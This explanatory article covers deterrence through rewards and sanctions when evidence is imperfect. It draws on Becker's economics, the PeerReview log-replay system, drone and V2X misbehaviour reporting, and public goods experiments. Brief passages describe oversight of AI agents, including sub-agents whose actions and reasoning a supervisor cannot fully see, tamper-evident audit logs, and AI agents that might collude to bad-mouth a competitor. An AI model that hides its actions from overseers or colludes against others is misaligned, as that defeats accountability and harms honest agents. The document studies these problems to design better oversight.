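# Reward and punishment among autonomous agents, and the evidence they depend on

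## What rewards, sanctions and evidence do in a shared system

Rewards and sanctions are the usual way to get independent agents to follow common rules when nobody can command them. An agent is anything that acts on its own in a shared environment, such as a person, a vehicle, a program or an AI system. Agents with different owners that interact under shared rules form an ecosystem, such as road traffic or an online market where software buys and sells for rival firms. A norm is an agreed rule that protects something of value to the ecosystem. The organisers of an ecosystem cannot reprogram every member, but they can use rewards and sanctions to make keeping a norm more beneficial to an agent than breaking it. To do this, they need evidence of what each agent did.

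The economic side of the idea comes from Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. In his account, offenders have the same basic motives as everybody else and differ only in their costs and benefits. Policy can then act on the probability of conviction and the size of the punishment.

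Artificial agents entered the discussion in 1996, when Brafman and Tennenholtz, in *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems*, imagined a warehouse shared by robots from several designers. The warehouse's designer sets traffic rules and requires robots to return every tool to its place. The rules work until a new designer, under pressure from his bosses, builds a robot that never returns tools, because returning them takes time. Brafman and Tennenholtz propose hard-wiring some of the warehouse's own robots to punish rule-breakers, and telling every designer about it. If the threatened punishment is severe enough, a rational designer has no reason to cheat, so the robots never have to carry it out.

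Brafman and Tennenholtz calculated what share of punishers would deter cheating in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting although both do better if both cooperate. Two robots that keep the rules get 2 each. A robot that cheats an ordinary rule-keeper gets 10, a gain of 8. If it meets a punisher, the punisher defects in return and the cheat gets −5, a loss of 7. Robots meet at random, so cheating is worse on average than keeping the rules only when the ratio of punishers to ordinary rule-keepers exceeds 8 to 7. More than half of the well-behaved robots would therefore have to be punishers, though a harsher punishment would reduce the number needed.

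The result assumes that punishers can observe the games or learn their outcomes, and that no well-meaning robot ever malfunctions. Neither assumption is safe in an open system. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) explains that even an AI agent that supervises others cannot see everything they do, because each sub-agent works from text the supervisor has not read, its parameters are opaque, and its reasoning may reach the supervisor only in part or not at all. Economists call this hidden action, or moral hazard. Closer monitoring reduces it but takes resources. *Trust Management in the Internet of Everything* (Buhnova, 2022) lists evidence collection alongside reward and punishment among the mechanisms that support an ecosystem's wellbeing.

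### When compliance pays

Write g for what an agent gains by breaking a norm and S for the sanction, the cost that the ecosystem imposes for the breach. Let p be the chance that the sanction falls on a violator, and q the chance that it falls on an agent that kept the norm. A violator expects g − pS. A compliant agent expects −qS. For an agent that cares only about the average outcome, compliance pays when

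(p − q)S > g.

False negatives (violations that escape detection or proof) lower p, and false positives (sanctions or accusations against innocent agents) raise q. The table applies the condition to a gain of 10.

| p | q | S | What compliance saves, (p − q)S | Expected loss of an honest agent, qS | Does compliance pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 50 | 15 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 50 | 7.5 | 7.5 | No |
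| 0.3 | 0.15 | 80 | 12 | 12 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 50 | 13.5 | 1.5 | Yes |

A violator expects to lose 15 in both of the top two rows. Deterrence fails in the second because an honest agent now expects to lose 7.5, so honesty saves only 7.5, which is less than the 10 the agent forgoes. Raising the sanction to 80 restores deterrence, but each honest agent then loses 12 on average despite having done nothing wrong. Better evidence also restores deterrence, with much smaller losses for honest agents, as the bottom row shows.

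Any sanction that deters violations must exceed g/(p − q), so an honest agent's expected loss must exceed gq/(p − q). If a violator is twice as likely as an innocent agent to be sanctioned, that minimum equals the whole gain from the violation, here 10. If the violator is ten times as likely, it drops to about 1.1. When p equals q, no sanction deters anybody. If rivals can frame an honest agent more easily than anyone can convict a guilty one, q exceeds p and a heavier sanction makes violation more attractive.

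Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2017), in *Carrots vs. Sticks*, derive the two probabilities from how often the enforcer inspects and how often it errs. If the enforcer inspects an agent with probability m, wrongly condemns a compliant agent with probability α and wrongly clears a violator with probability β, then p = m(1 − β), q = mα, and the difference between them is m(1 − α − β). The figures of 0.3 and 0.15 would arise if the enforcer inspected half the agents with a test that misses 40% of violators and condemns 30% of the innocent. Because both kinds of error reduce the difference in the same way, standard theory treats convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty as equally harmful to deterrence, as Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) point out. Experimenters have tested this equivalence in the laboratory. Even if the two errors weaken deterrence equally, they fall on very different parties.

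Becker used the product of probability and punishment to argue that, if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few and punish them severely. Police and courts are expensive, while a larger fine costs society almost nothing because somebody else receives what the offender loses. False positives make this policy less appealing. In the row with a sanction of 80, halving the inspections and doubling the sanction to 160 leaves both deterrence and an honest agent's expected loss at 12, but instead of 15 innocent agents in every hundred losing 80, seven or eight lose 160. Agents that dislike risk may stay out of such a system. A sanction also cannot take more than an agent owns. Becker noted the common view among judges that certainty of conviction deters more than severity, but in his model that holds only for offenders who like risk.

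### What changes when the incentive is a reward

Rewards enter the condition in the same form. Let R be the reward, a the chance that a compliant agent receives it and b the chance that a violator does. Compliance then pays when

(p − q)S + (a − b)R > g.

In the failing row of the table, sanctions contributed 7.5 and left a gap of 2.5. A reward of 5 that reaches 90% of compliant agents and 30% of violators adds 3, which is enough to close the gap. A reward of any size adds nothing if compliant agents and violators are equally likely to receive it.

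The same arithmetic applies when the enforcer sees only results. Rauba and colleagues describe a mine owner who can see whether a miner finds gold but not whether the miner works hard. The miner finds gold two times in three with hard work and one time in three without. Because the difference is one third, a bonus for finding gold must be worth at least three times the effort to make hard work worthwhile for a miner who is indifferent to risk.

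A reward of 50 and a sanction of 50 are interchangeable to an agent deciding whether to comply, if the evidence behind them is equally good, but Oliver (1980) showed in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action* that they differ for whoever supplies them. Rewards go to those who comply and punishments to those who do not, so as compliance spreads, the total cost of rewards rises and that of punishments falls. If 90 agents in a hundred comply, rewarding them at 50 each costs 4,500, while imposing 50 on each of the others costs 500. If only ten comply, rewards cost 500 and punishments 4,500, and the two cost the same when half comply. Oliver used this to explain why charities print the names of large donors, who are a small group, whereas strikes and traffic rules, which need nearly everyone to comply, rely on punishment.

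A threat that works can also be reused, because the punishment is never carried out. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest imagine a dictator with a single bullet who confronts people one at a time. Each gives in, so the dictator still has the bullet for the next. This works only if people know the order in which the dictator will confront them and cannot act together. It helps to explain how a country can govern millions with relatively few prison cells, and why the power to punish invites abuse in a way that the power to reward does not. But the punishment stays unused only if the evidence is good. With q at 0.15, a hundred perfectly obedient agents still receive 15 sanctions on average.

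Punishment also requires detecting violators, which takes effort. Everyone enjoys the resulting order whether or not they helped enforce it, so each agent is tempted to leave the work to others, a problem called second-order free-riding. Oliver adds that enforcement tends to go in cycles because, when nearly everyone complies, pursuing the last few violators is not worth the effort. Enforcement then lapses until there are enough violations to make it worthwhile again. People who are punished may also turn hostile and retaliate against those who punished them.

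The difference between rewards and sanctions that matters most for evidence is that an enforcer must prove good conduct to give a reward and a violation to impose a sanction. Rewards have an advantage here because a compliant agent welcomes inspection and volunteers evidence, while a violator facing a sanction hides it. The advantage disappears when the norm is a prohibition. In Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest's example of corruption, an inspection may uncover a bribe but cannot establish that an official never took one. The same problem arises with rules against collusion or leaking data.

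An organiser can get round this by paying everyone in advance, or by default, and taking the money back if a violation is proved. A salary high enough to make dismissal a serious loss works this way. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest show that such a payment has many of the properties of a sanction, but has the drawback that agents nobody inspected keep the money whether they behaved or not.

Rewards and sanctions don't work if agents distrust the enforcer. An enforcer can save money by denying that an agent earned a promised reward, or make money by inventing violations if it keeps the fines. An agent that expects either has no reason to comply. Evidence therefore also has to keep the enforcer from misrepresenting what agents did.

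### Five questions about the evidence

Whether evidence is indisputable depends on at least five questions: who acted, whether the record is unaltered, whether it is complete, whether the act broke the norm, and whether an outsider can check all this. Even with four of these settled, a system can still convict an innocent agent or clear a guilty one.

PeerReview is a useful test case because its designers were explicit about what it could not do. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) built it for networks of computers whose owners do not trust one another. Each computer signs its messages with a cryptographic key and keeps a log of everything it sends and receives. Any other computer can request the log and replay it through a reference copy of the software. If the replay does not match the log, the log is proof of the fault.

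Attribution, or establishing who acted, depends here on the signatures and on a firm link between each key and one lasting identity. Without that link, an exposed computer could return under another name, which the literature on trust calls whitewashing. With AI agents, one owner may run many copies of the same model at once, so *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls for persistent identifiers for individual running agents, not just for types or models. Because a signature identifies a key and not its holder, the scheme in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) prevents an agent from later denying an action in the signed log only if nobody has stolen its organisation's signing key.

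Cryptography works best for checking whether the record has been altered. In a common method, each log entry includes a short fingerprint of the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from there on. An owner who controls the whole log could still rewrite it and recompute every fingerprint, so *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) requires a check against keys and a checkpoint (an earlier state of the log) held by another party. This makes the record tamper-evident, meaning that others can detect a change or deletion, but not tamper-proof, although operators often use that word.

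It is harder to show that a log is complete than that it is intact, because an intact log can still omit an event that matters. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proposes testing a log against a second record that the agent does not write, and concedes that this test cannot detect the omission of events that no second record covers. Haeberlen and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a server that has ten units of storage to lend. If it grants eight units to one client and five to another at the same time, it breaks the protocol, but each client sees only a grant that looks proper. The clients can expose the server only by comparing their grants. If a client that saw a violation colludes with the violator and stays silent, the others may never learn of it.

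A computer that ignores a request looks just like one behind a slow connection, so PeerReview uses two verdicts. It marks a computer as exposed only on proof of misbehaviour, and by design never exposes one that followed the protocol. It marks a computer as suspected when that computer has not acknowledged a message. Honest computers can refuse to deal with a suspect until it acknowledges the message, which clears it at once. In terms of the deterrence condition, exposure brings q down to zero but misses some violations. Suspicion catches more of them but will sometimes affect innocent computers, which is tolerable because the consequence is mild and they can end it themselves.

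Even a complete and authentic record does not settle whether the act broke the norm. PeerReview can check this mechanically because its norm is a program that always does the same thing given the same inputs. Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge that this test misses some bad behaviour. In a storage-sharing network whose members may declare any contribution, a freeloader who declares zero defeats the network's purpose without breaking a rule. If the rules required a minimum, the same conduct would be a provable fault. A weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale also passes, since replaying the log cannot show how strong the wind was. Agents built on language models are even less suited to mechanical checking, because their behaviour is hard to predict and their norms are often in ordinary language. A verifier, whether a person, a program or another AI model, therefore has to judge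 whether the evidence shows a violation, and its errors affect p and q.

*Right to History* (2026) distinguishes between knowing what an agent did, proving it to third parties, and verifying that it stayed within its authorised bounds. It argues that developers of agent software have built plenty of permissions and approval switches but little that produces a record others can verify. This gap matters most in disputes between organisations. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) notes that one party may control the records, someone may have altered them, and the live services that could confirm them may no longer be available when they are reviewed. It proposes preserving the evidence in a form that a reviewer can check offline. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever runs the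 software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping audit trails coherent across organisations. An open ecosystem may have no such operator, or one with a stake in the outcome.

Good evidence also takes many messages to gather. If PeerReview is to catch every detectable fault, its message traffic grows with the square of the number of computers, which limits it to networks of some hundreds. If the operators settle for a high probability of detection, traffic grows only with the logarithm, and much larger networks become feasible. Because this lowers p, the sanction must be larger, and the operators can use the deterrence condition to calculate how much larger. Some acts, however, do damage that no later sanction can repair. Haeberlen and colleagues mention a machine that wrongly pays out cash and a fault that deletes every copy of a file. To prevent such acts, the organisers need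 a system in which the agent cannot perform them at all.

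## Vehicles and drones that report each other's misbehaviour

PeerReview can prove a computer at fault because every participant has a copy of the program the computer should be running. Vehicles and drones from different makers have no such common program. Buhnova proposes that each agent instead declare how it intends to behave. Other agents compare its conduct with the declaration and report deviations. These reports affect the agent's reputation, which determines how the ecosystem treats it.

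### Trust scores and digital twins

In Buhnova's scheme, an agent considering whether to rely on another uses both direct and indirect trust. Direct trust comes from its own past and present dealings with the other agent. Indirect trust comes from the opinions of peers it already trusts and from an authority that tracks reputations. The agent also considers its situation, such as how much harm it risks and whether anyone would compensate it. It then applies a threshold or a more detailed policy to decide.

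Rewards and punishments can depend on an agent's score or on the score's recent change. If the score falls from 0.9 to 0.7, a rule based on the level may still reward the agent, while a rule based on the change would punish it at once. If the score climbs from 0.2 to 0.4, the first rule may punish the agent, while the second would reward it. Agents can exploit both rules. Buhnova describes agents that offer excellent service only when their reputation has sunk too low, and others that alternate between good and bad service to avoid a bad label. Such agents can misbehave under the first rule for as long as their score stays above the threshold, and under the second they may collect a reward for every recovery.

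Buhnova illustrates the scheme with two drones that might collide. Drone 1 cannot safely learn about an unfamiliar drone by flying close to it, so it first asks Drone 2 for a digital twin, a software model of its intended behaviour. If Drone 1 finds no harmful actions in the model, it compares Drone 2's actual flight with it. If Drone 2 deviates, Drone 1 reports it to the authority, which can lower Drone 2's reputation and watch it more closely. If the reputation falls too low or the threat becomes too great, the authority can also restrict what Drone 2 may do. These restrictions should adapt to the circumstances, because the authority may have misjudged the drone.

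Iqbal and Buhnova first proposed this check in *Model-based Approach for Building Trust in Autonomous Drones through Digital Twins* (2022). *Digital Twins for Trust Building in Autonomous Drones through Dynamic Safety Evaluation* (Iqbal, Buhnova and Cioroaica, 2023) describes what the twin could contain. Its example is a finite-state machine, which lists 23 states the drone can be in, such as braking or changing lane, and the events that move it from one to another. One safety rule requires the drone to stay at least 40 metres from other drones. The twin broadcasts the drone's expected positions, and drones periodically compare the positions they receive with those they anticipated. Trust rises when behaviour matches the declaration, and a drone can keep away, slow down or stop when it does not. This was a proof of concept, and error rates were not measured.

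*Trust Management between Systems*, an overview of the Lasaris research group's work, describes a follow-up in which Iqbal, Bangui and Rossi (2025) simulated a drone delivery system under various attacks on trust. They used machine learning to estimate how well the drones in a swarm coordinated, and classified each drone as trusted or malicious. The overview still lists as an open question what should happen when the system misjudges an agent.

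A drone may misjudge another by relying on an inaccurate declaration. Buhnova warns that a very sensitive check may lead a drone to report a well-behaved one for a slight deviation. For example, a drone whose digital twin ignores the wind will drift off its declared path without any bad intent. A wider tolerance would prevent this false positive but would also give a malicious drone more room to deviate unnoticed.

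### Why the authority has to keep the evidence

If Drone 2 contests a lower score, the authority can justify its decision only if it has kept the declaration, the flight data and the report. It can also use these records to correct the score if the declaration was inaccurate. Buhnova also wants evidence collected over long periods, because patterns can reveal intentions that a single observation cannot. For example, a drone that drifts a little on every windy day probably has a poor model, but one that drifts only when it passes a particular company's drones should be investigated further.

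In *Taxonomy of Governance Mechanisms for Trust Management In Smart Dynamic Ecosystems* (2024), Kusnirakova and Buhnova call for mechanisms to reassess trust scores, correct miscalculations and compensate agents harmed by them, though they cite only one earlier paper on compensation. They also suggest that members earn tokens for serving the ecosystem's shared goals and spend them later when they want to put their own goals first. They organise ideas from the literature without testing them, and acknowledge that there is very little understanding of what such mechanisms could look like.

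There is no evidence for or against a newcomer. According to Buhnova, current schemes give newcomers a score between 0 and 0.5, where 0.5 is neutral. A newcomer that starts near 0.5 can do harm before anyone identifies it as untrustworthy, and an agent with a bad record can get the same fresh start by rejoining under a new identity (whitewashing). A newcomer that starts near 0 may never get the chance to earn trust, because no one will deal with it. Old scores may also mean little for agents that have been inactive for a long time, so Kusnirakova and Buhnova would let a high score decay towards neutral.

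### How a car loses the right to be believed

Engineers have worked out a similar arrangement for road vehicles in much more detail. Vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication lets cars broadcast their position, speed and hazard warnings to one another and to roadside equipment. Each car signs its messages with a key, and other cars have reason to believe the messages because of a certificate, a digital document that authenticates the key.

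*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (2018) describes the American design, which the industry partnership Crash Avoidance Metrics Partners developed under an agreement with the US Department of Transportation. According to ISO/TC 204's *ITS cybersecurity controls*, a car uses a long-term enrolment credential to prove that it is a legitimate device and to request short-lived pseudonym certificates, with which it signs messages. The pseudonyms change to make the car hard to track.

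Testing devices before they join avoids the newcomer's problem. Under ISO/TC 204's *US SCMS Manager Policy*, only compliant devices receive certificates, so other vehicles can trust a new car from its first message, without it having to build up a score.

But a message with a valid certificate can still be false. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) points out that an enrolled car with tampered sensors can broadcast a false position that passes every cryptographic check. Receiving cars therefore have to judge whether the content is plausible. They can look for an impossible speed or, as *V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service* (2021) suggests, a reported object that lies outside the range of the sending car's sensors.

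*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* describes a design in which a car that detects something suspicious can send a misbehaviour report. The report includes the suspicious messages, their certificates, and the reporter's own certificate and signature. A registration authority combines and shuffles reports from several cars before passing them on, so that nobody can use them to reconstruct a reporter's route. A misbehaviour authority then looks for patterns across the reports, investigates and, if necessary, has the certificates of the car that sent the suspicious messages revoked. That car can still drive, but other cars learn which certificates were revoked and disregard its messages.

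The process covers defective equipment as well as deliberate deception. Revocation can deter owners from tampering with their cars. When a sensor breaks, there is no deception to deter, but revocation still protects other road users from false information, whether or not the car's owner deserved a sanction.

Standards for reporting misbehaviour are more developed than the rules for judging the reports. SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024) specifies a report format for the American system. ETSI's *Misbehaviour Reporting service* (2026), the current European standard, requires a report to identify the suspect as the reporting station knows it, so a car can report only observations it can attribute to specific services and messages. However, ETSI notes that the European certificate policy leaves the requirements for the reporting system to a future release. 5GAA's *Credential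 Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025) found no common certificate policy in the US or Canada, only incomplete ones that a few providers had written for themselves. The policy that ISO/TC 204 summarises is meant to provide a common framework, including misbehaviour authorities and revocation lists.

Revocation also takes time to reach every vehicle. *Towards a Zero Trust Decentralized Identity Management System for Secure Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) explains that revocation lists need frequent updates that use a lot of bandwidth, which is impractical among fast-moving vehicles. Until a car has the latest list, it may still believe a sender whose certificates the authority has revoked. Frequent pseudonym changes add to the load, but they make cars harder to track.

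### How much a report proves

Suppose that one vehicle in 1,000 misbehaves, and that a detector catches 99% of misbehaving vehicles and wrongly reports 1% of honest ones. Among 100,000 vehicles, it reports 99 of the 100 that misbehave and 999 of the 99,900 that are honest. Only about 9% of its 1,098 reports are correct. The share is this low, even though the detector is accurate, because honest vehicles are so much more common than misbehaving ones.

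If the authority waits until a second detector has independently reported the same vehicle, about 98 misbehaving vehicles and ten honest ones remain, so about 91% of the vehicles with two reports against them are guilty. Requiring a third independent report would raise this to 99.9%.

Acting on a single report easily satisfies the deterrence condition, but ten of every eleven vehicles that the authority punishes are innocent. With p at 0.99 and q at 0.01, a sanction only slightly larger than the gain from a violation is enough to deter it, and an honest vehicle's expected loss is about a hundredth of that gain. The condition compares one violator's prospects with one honest agent's, and leaves out how many there are of each.

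When sanctions succeed in deterring misbehaviour, a larger share of the remaining reports are false. If sanctions reduced misbehaviour to one vehicle in 10,000, a single report would be right about 1% of the time, and two independent reports only about half the time. An authority therefore needs stronger evidence for each sanction once violations have become rare.

Requiring two reports weakens deterrence only slightly where traffic is dense, since p falls from 99% to 98%, but on an empty road there may be no second witness. If the 1% false-alarm rate applies to each encounter and errors are independent, an honest vehicle has a 63% chance of at least one false report in 100 encounters. The authority therefore has to consider how often others checked a vehicle as well as how often they reported it.

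The error rates in this example are illustrative, and published results are hard to convert into rates for real roads. *Robust trust management in Intelligent Transportation System* (2025) reports that its machine-learning system beat earlier models by up to 10% in precision across various simulated attacks. Precision is the share of accusations that are right, so it depends on how common attackers are in the test. In this example, 9% of the detector's accusations are right when one vehicle in 1,000 misbehaves, but 92% would be right if one in ten did.

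Many researchers test their detectors on VeReMi, a simulated dataset that labels every message as genuine or false. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026), for example, uses its messages with false positions, random speeds and deliberate delays. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) adds simulated data on how receiving vehicles respond and how this affects traffic, so researchers can separate false messages that cause danger from those that only count as detections.

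### When witnesses make the same mistake

Two reports are much stronger evidence than one only if the detectors are unlikely to make the same mistake. Two cars of the same model may have the same faulty sensor or software, and both may detect a vehicle where there is none. The table shows how the earlier example changes when some false alarms have a shared cause that makes both detectors report the same honest vehicle, while the remaining errors are independent.

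| Evidence, per 100,000 vehicles | Misbehaving vehicles reported | Honest vehicles reported | Share of accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| Two reports, all errors independent | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| Two reports, 10% of false alarms shared | 98 | 109 | 47% |
| Two reports, half of false alarms shared | 98 | 504 | 16% |

Even if only a tenth of false alarms have a shared cause, a vehicle with two reports against it is more likely to be innocent than guilty. More reports would help little, because a fault common to all the vehicles would make each of them send a false report.

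In *SAFE*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut (2026) found that witnesses can make the same mistake even when all of them are honest and their sensors work. In her simulation of an eight-kilometre stretch of motorway, vehicles that passed a hazard broadcast whether it was still there. Following vehicles recorded these messages until they were 300 metres from the hazard. When they came within 100 metres, they compared each sender's last message with what they saw and sent a positive or negative rating to a central unit. If the hazard had cleared between the message and the check, an honest sender got a negative rating for a message that was true when sent.

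Before the hazard cleared, all ratings were positive. In the two rounds of scoring afterwards, more than half were negative. Over the whole run, the system blacklisted 20 of the 72 vehicles it evaluated, and all 20 were honest. The scoring formula helps explain why a few outdated ratings could get an honest vehicle blacklisted. A score is roughly the average of ratings of +1 and −1, weighted by how much the system trusts each reporter, and the system blacklists vehicles that score 0.2 or below. Two negative ratings out of five are enough to blacklist a vehicle among the more active half if its reporters are equally trusted.

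Blacklisting also harmed the system, which then ignored both the warnings and the ratings of excluded vehicles. In the proposed remedy, vehicles keep recording messages until they have left the area and then send one further set of ratings. This reduced the number of blacklisted vehicles to six of 78 but required 2.6 times as many ratings. The number of negative ratings hardly changed (42 instead of 45), but newer positive ones outweighed them. Abasıkeleş-Turgut ran each configuration only once and did not include attackers, so the experiment shows how the error arises but not how common it would be on real roads.

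*IPEK* (2026) revokes a vehicle only after its score has stayed below a threshold for several consecutive rounds, so that one burst of negative ratings cannot remove an honest vehicle. If each round had an independent 1% chance of producing a wrongly low score, the chance of three in a row would be one in a million. But a faulty sensor or an outdated map may cause errors in all three rounds. The delay also gives a malicious vehicle more time before it is revoked.

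Witnesses can also agree because they have conspired. Buhnova uses the term "bad-mouthing" for a group of agents giving a trustworthy agent bad ratings, and AI agents could do the same to a competitor. Abasıkeleş-Turgut notes that her system works only if honest witnesses of an event outnumber colluding ones. If all the witnesses are malicious, the authority needs another source of evidence, such as roadside sensors. A car with several pseudonymous certificates could also pose as several witnesses, unless the authority can tell that the certificates belong to the same car.

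If witnesses disagree, the authority may not know which to believe. *V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service* suggests that when two cars send inconsistent accounts of what they sense, both may come under more suspicion. This is reasonable as a temporary precaution, but if it were grounds for revocation, a malicious car could harm an honest one by contradicting it.

### Preparing for an investigation

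To find out whether two reports share a cause, an investigator needs to know which sensors and software produced them, and what each car received and when. This information is often lost unless somebody planned to keep it. Engineers use the term "forensic readiness" for designing a system so that usable evidence exists if an investigation is needed.

Buhnova's colleagues studied this in Masaryk University's *Forensic Support for Building Trust in Smart Software Ecosystems*, a project that ran from April 2023 to December 2025 and involved the university's faculties of informatics and law. The project aimed to produce "complete, undeniable and authentic" evidence that could show how an incident happened and which software agents were accountable, and inform later decisions about trust. Its publications include a 2024 tool for designing forensic-ready software. Lasaris distinguishes evidence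 from before an incident, which may reveal that an agent is trying to misbehave, from evidence gathered afterwards to identify the source or decide whether a correction is needed.

Where the evidence is stored matters as much as what it contains. *Risk-Oriented Design Approach For Forensic-Ready Software Systems* (2021) considers a service that parks users' autonomous cars. It treats potential evidence inside the car as unusable because investigators cannot expect the user to cooperate, so the operator needs its own records. *The Role of Vehicles in Digital Forensic Investigations* (2026) reports that more evidence is now available outside the car, and cites work that reconstructed drivers' activities from smartphones and manufacturers' servers. Such records can help clear an innocent driver, but they also reveal where people went, which pseudonym certificates are supposed to conceal. If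 the dispute is about a faulty sensor, the manufacturer that holds the data may itself be at fault.

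## People who punish on uncertain information

The authority that judges reports about vehicles can wait for a second witness before it acts, but many groups have no such authority, so each member must decide alone whether what they saw justifies punishing someone. Economists have studied such decisions in the laboratory for about 25 years. A few have shown players false information about one another to find out how much error a system of punishment can tolerate.

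### The public goods game

Most of these experiments use the public goods game. *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010) uses a typical version. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a common pool. Each token in the pool pays 0.4 tokens to every player, including those who put nothing in. A contributed token therefore earns the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 0.4 to its contributor.

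Each player ends the round with 32 tokens if all four contribute everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. A player who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything ends with 44 and leaves them with 24 each. Whatever the others do, a player earns 12 tokens more by contributing nothing than by contributing everything. When people play repeatedly and cannot punish, they usually contribute about half of what they have at first, then less and less.

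In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2003, first published in *Nature* in 2002), Fehr and Gaechter let players pay to reduce the earnings of others after seeing what each had contributed. Cooperation flourished when players could punish and broke down when they could not. A selfish player would never punish, preferring to leave the expense to others, which is called second-order free-riding. Fehr and Gaechter concluded that people punish anyway because free riders make them angry.

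Punishment can raise contributions and still leave a group poorer, because it takes tokens from both the punisher and the target. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, ran pairs of games that differed only in whether players could punish. With 7,100 online participants, they varied 14 features of the game at once, such as group size, number of rounds and whether players could chat. In their first set of games, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had, but it lowered earnings from 71% to 63% of the possible gain from cooperation. In the second set, earnings fell less, from 72% to 68%, and the drop was only borderline significant.

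The effect of punishment varied widely around these averages, from a 44% reduction in the gain from cooperation to a 43% increase, depending on the features of the game. Whether players could communicate was by far the best predictor of how well they did with punishment. The 14 features did not include the accuracy of players' information about contributions, so all of this variation arose without false signals.

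### Punishing on a doubtful signal

Grechenig and colleagues varied the accuracy of that information. Their players, mostly undergraduates in Bonn, stayed in the same group of four for ten rounds. After each round, every player saw a separate signal of what each of the others had contributed. The signals were always accurate in one version of the game, 90% accurate in another and 50% accurate in a third. A wrong signal was a random number between 0 and 20. Players knew the error rate but not which signals were wrong. They could then keep ten extra tokens or spend some or all of them on punishment. Each token spent took three tokens from the target.

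Players punished more often when signals were less accurate, although Grechenig and colleagues had expected them to hold back when they might punish an innocent person. Players used 13% of their opportunities to punish when signals were accurate, 18% when a tenth were wrong and 25% when half were wrong. Individual punishments became slightly milder, but total spending on punishment was almost two thirds higher with the worst signals than with accurate ones. Players also relied less on the less accurate signals, so they punished more haphazardly and punished many cooperators.

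Players who had contributed less than average raised their next contribution by about 0.7 tokens for each token that others spent on punishing them, while players who had contributed the average or more cut theirs by about 0.5. These reactions did not differ significantly between accurate and inaccurate signals. Contributors knew that a punishment might be an honest mistake, but apparently did not take this into account.

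Together, the four players had better evidence than any one of them had alone, because three players observed each contribution and their errors were independent. Even when each signal was right only half the time, a number seen by two of the three would be correct about 93% of the time. But the players had no way to compare what they had seen. Two cars with the same faulty sensor have the opposite problem, since they can compare readings but make the same errors.

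### Whether harsher punishment makes up for errors

Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, tested whether a heavier sanction could compensate for weak evidence. They had 339 students at the University of New South Wales play in groups of three for 50 rounds. In each round, a player contributed either all 20 tokens or none, and each contribution paid ten tokens to every member. In the noisy games, the computer recorded one contribution in ten as "no contribution" and showed this false record to the whole group. It never recorded a free rider as a contributor.

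With regular punishment, each token a player spent took three from the target, up to what the target had earned from the game in that round. Strong punishment took six per token, without that limit. The table combines the results with those of Grechenig and colleagues, and lists separately what players gained from higher contributions and what they lost through punishment, in tokens per player per round.

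| Experiment | Errors | Contribution without punishment | Contribution with punishment | Gain from higher contributions | Loss from punishment | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grechenig and colleagues | None | 9.2 | 16.8 | 4.6 | 3.4 | +1.2 |
| Grechenig and colleagues | 10% | 9.2 | 16.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Grechenig and colleagues | 50% | 8.8 | 11.3 | 1.5 | 5.6 | −4.1 |
| Ambrus and Greiner, regular | None | 5.6 | 12.4 | 3.4 | 2.5 | +0.9 |
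| Ambrus and Greiner, regular | 10% | 4.0 | 9.6 | 2.8 | 5.7 | −2.9 |
| Ambrus and Greiner, strong | None | 5.6 | 17.6 | 6.0 | 3.4 | +2.6 |
| Ambrus and Greiner, strong | 10% | 4.0 | 16.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 | +1.5 |

Grechenig and colleagues ran no game with 10% errors and no punishment, so that row uses the game with accurate signals as its baseline. They took the baseline figures from an earlier experiment in the same laboratory.

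In both experiments, errors did little harm unless players could respond to the false information by punishing. With 10% errors, the groups in Grechenig and colleagues' experiment contributed almost as much as groups with accurate signals, but punishment used up the whole gain. With 50% errors, players earned 31.2 tokens a round when they could punish and 35.3 when they could not, although any group that could punish could have earned the higher amount by not doing so.

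Regular punishment did even worse in Ambrus and Greiner's noisy games, where players spent more than twice as much on it as players with accurate records did. The resulting loss of 2.9 tokens is statistically significant in their regression but not in a simpler comparison of group averages. Strong punishment restored most of the cooperation, bringing contributions back to 16 tokens. Players then earned slightly more than players who could not punish, but the difference was not statistically significant.

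Strong punishment also made each mistake more expensive for the player wrongly accused. A record of "no contribution" cost a player about seven tokens on average under regular punishment and ten, half of a round's allowance, under strong punishment. Because strong punishment left fewer real free riders, a larger share of these records was wrong. The average contributions imply about 29%, compared with 8% under regular punishment. The same thing happens when vehicles rarely misbehave and most reports about them are mistaken.

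Contributors tended to give less after others punished them. The effect was smaller when the public record had wrongly shown them as free riders, perhaps because they could see the record and understood why they had been punished. Grechenig and colleagues' players never learned what signal their punishers had seen. If this explanation is right, showing an accused agent the evidence against it may preserve some of its willingness to cooperate, even when the evidence is wrong.

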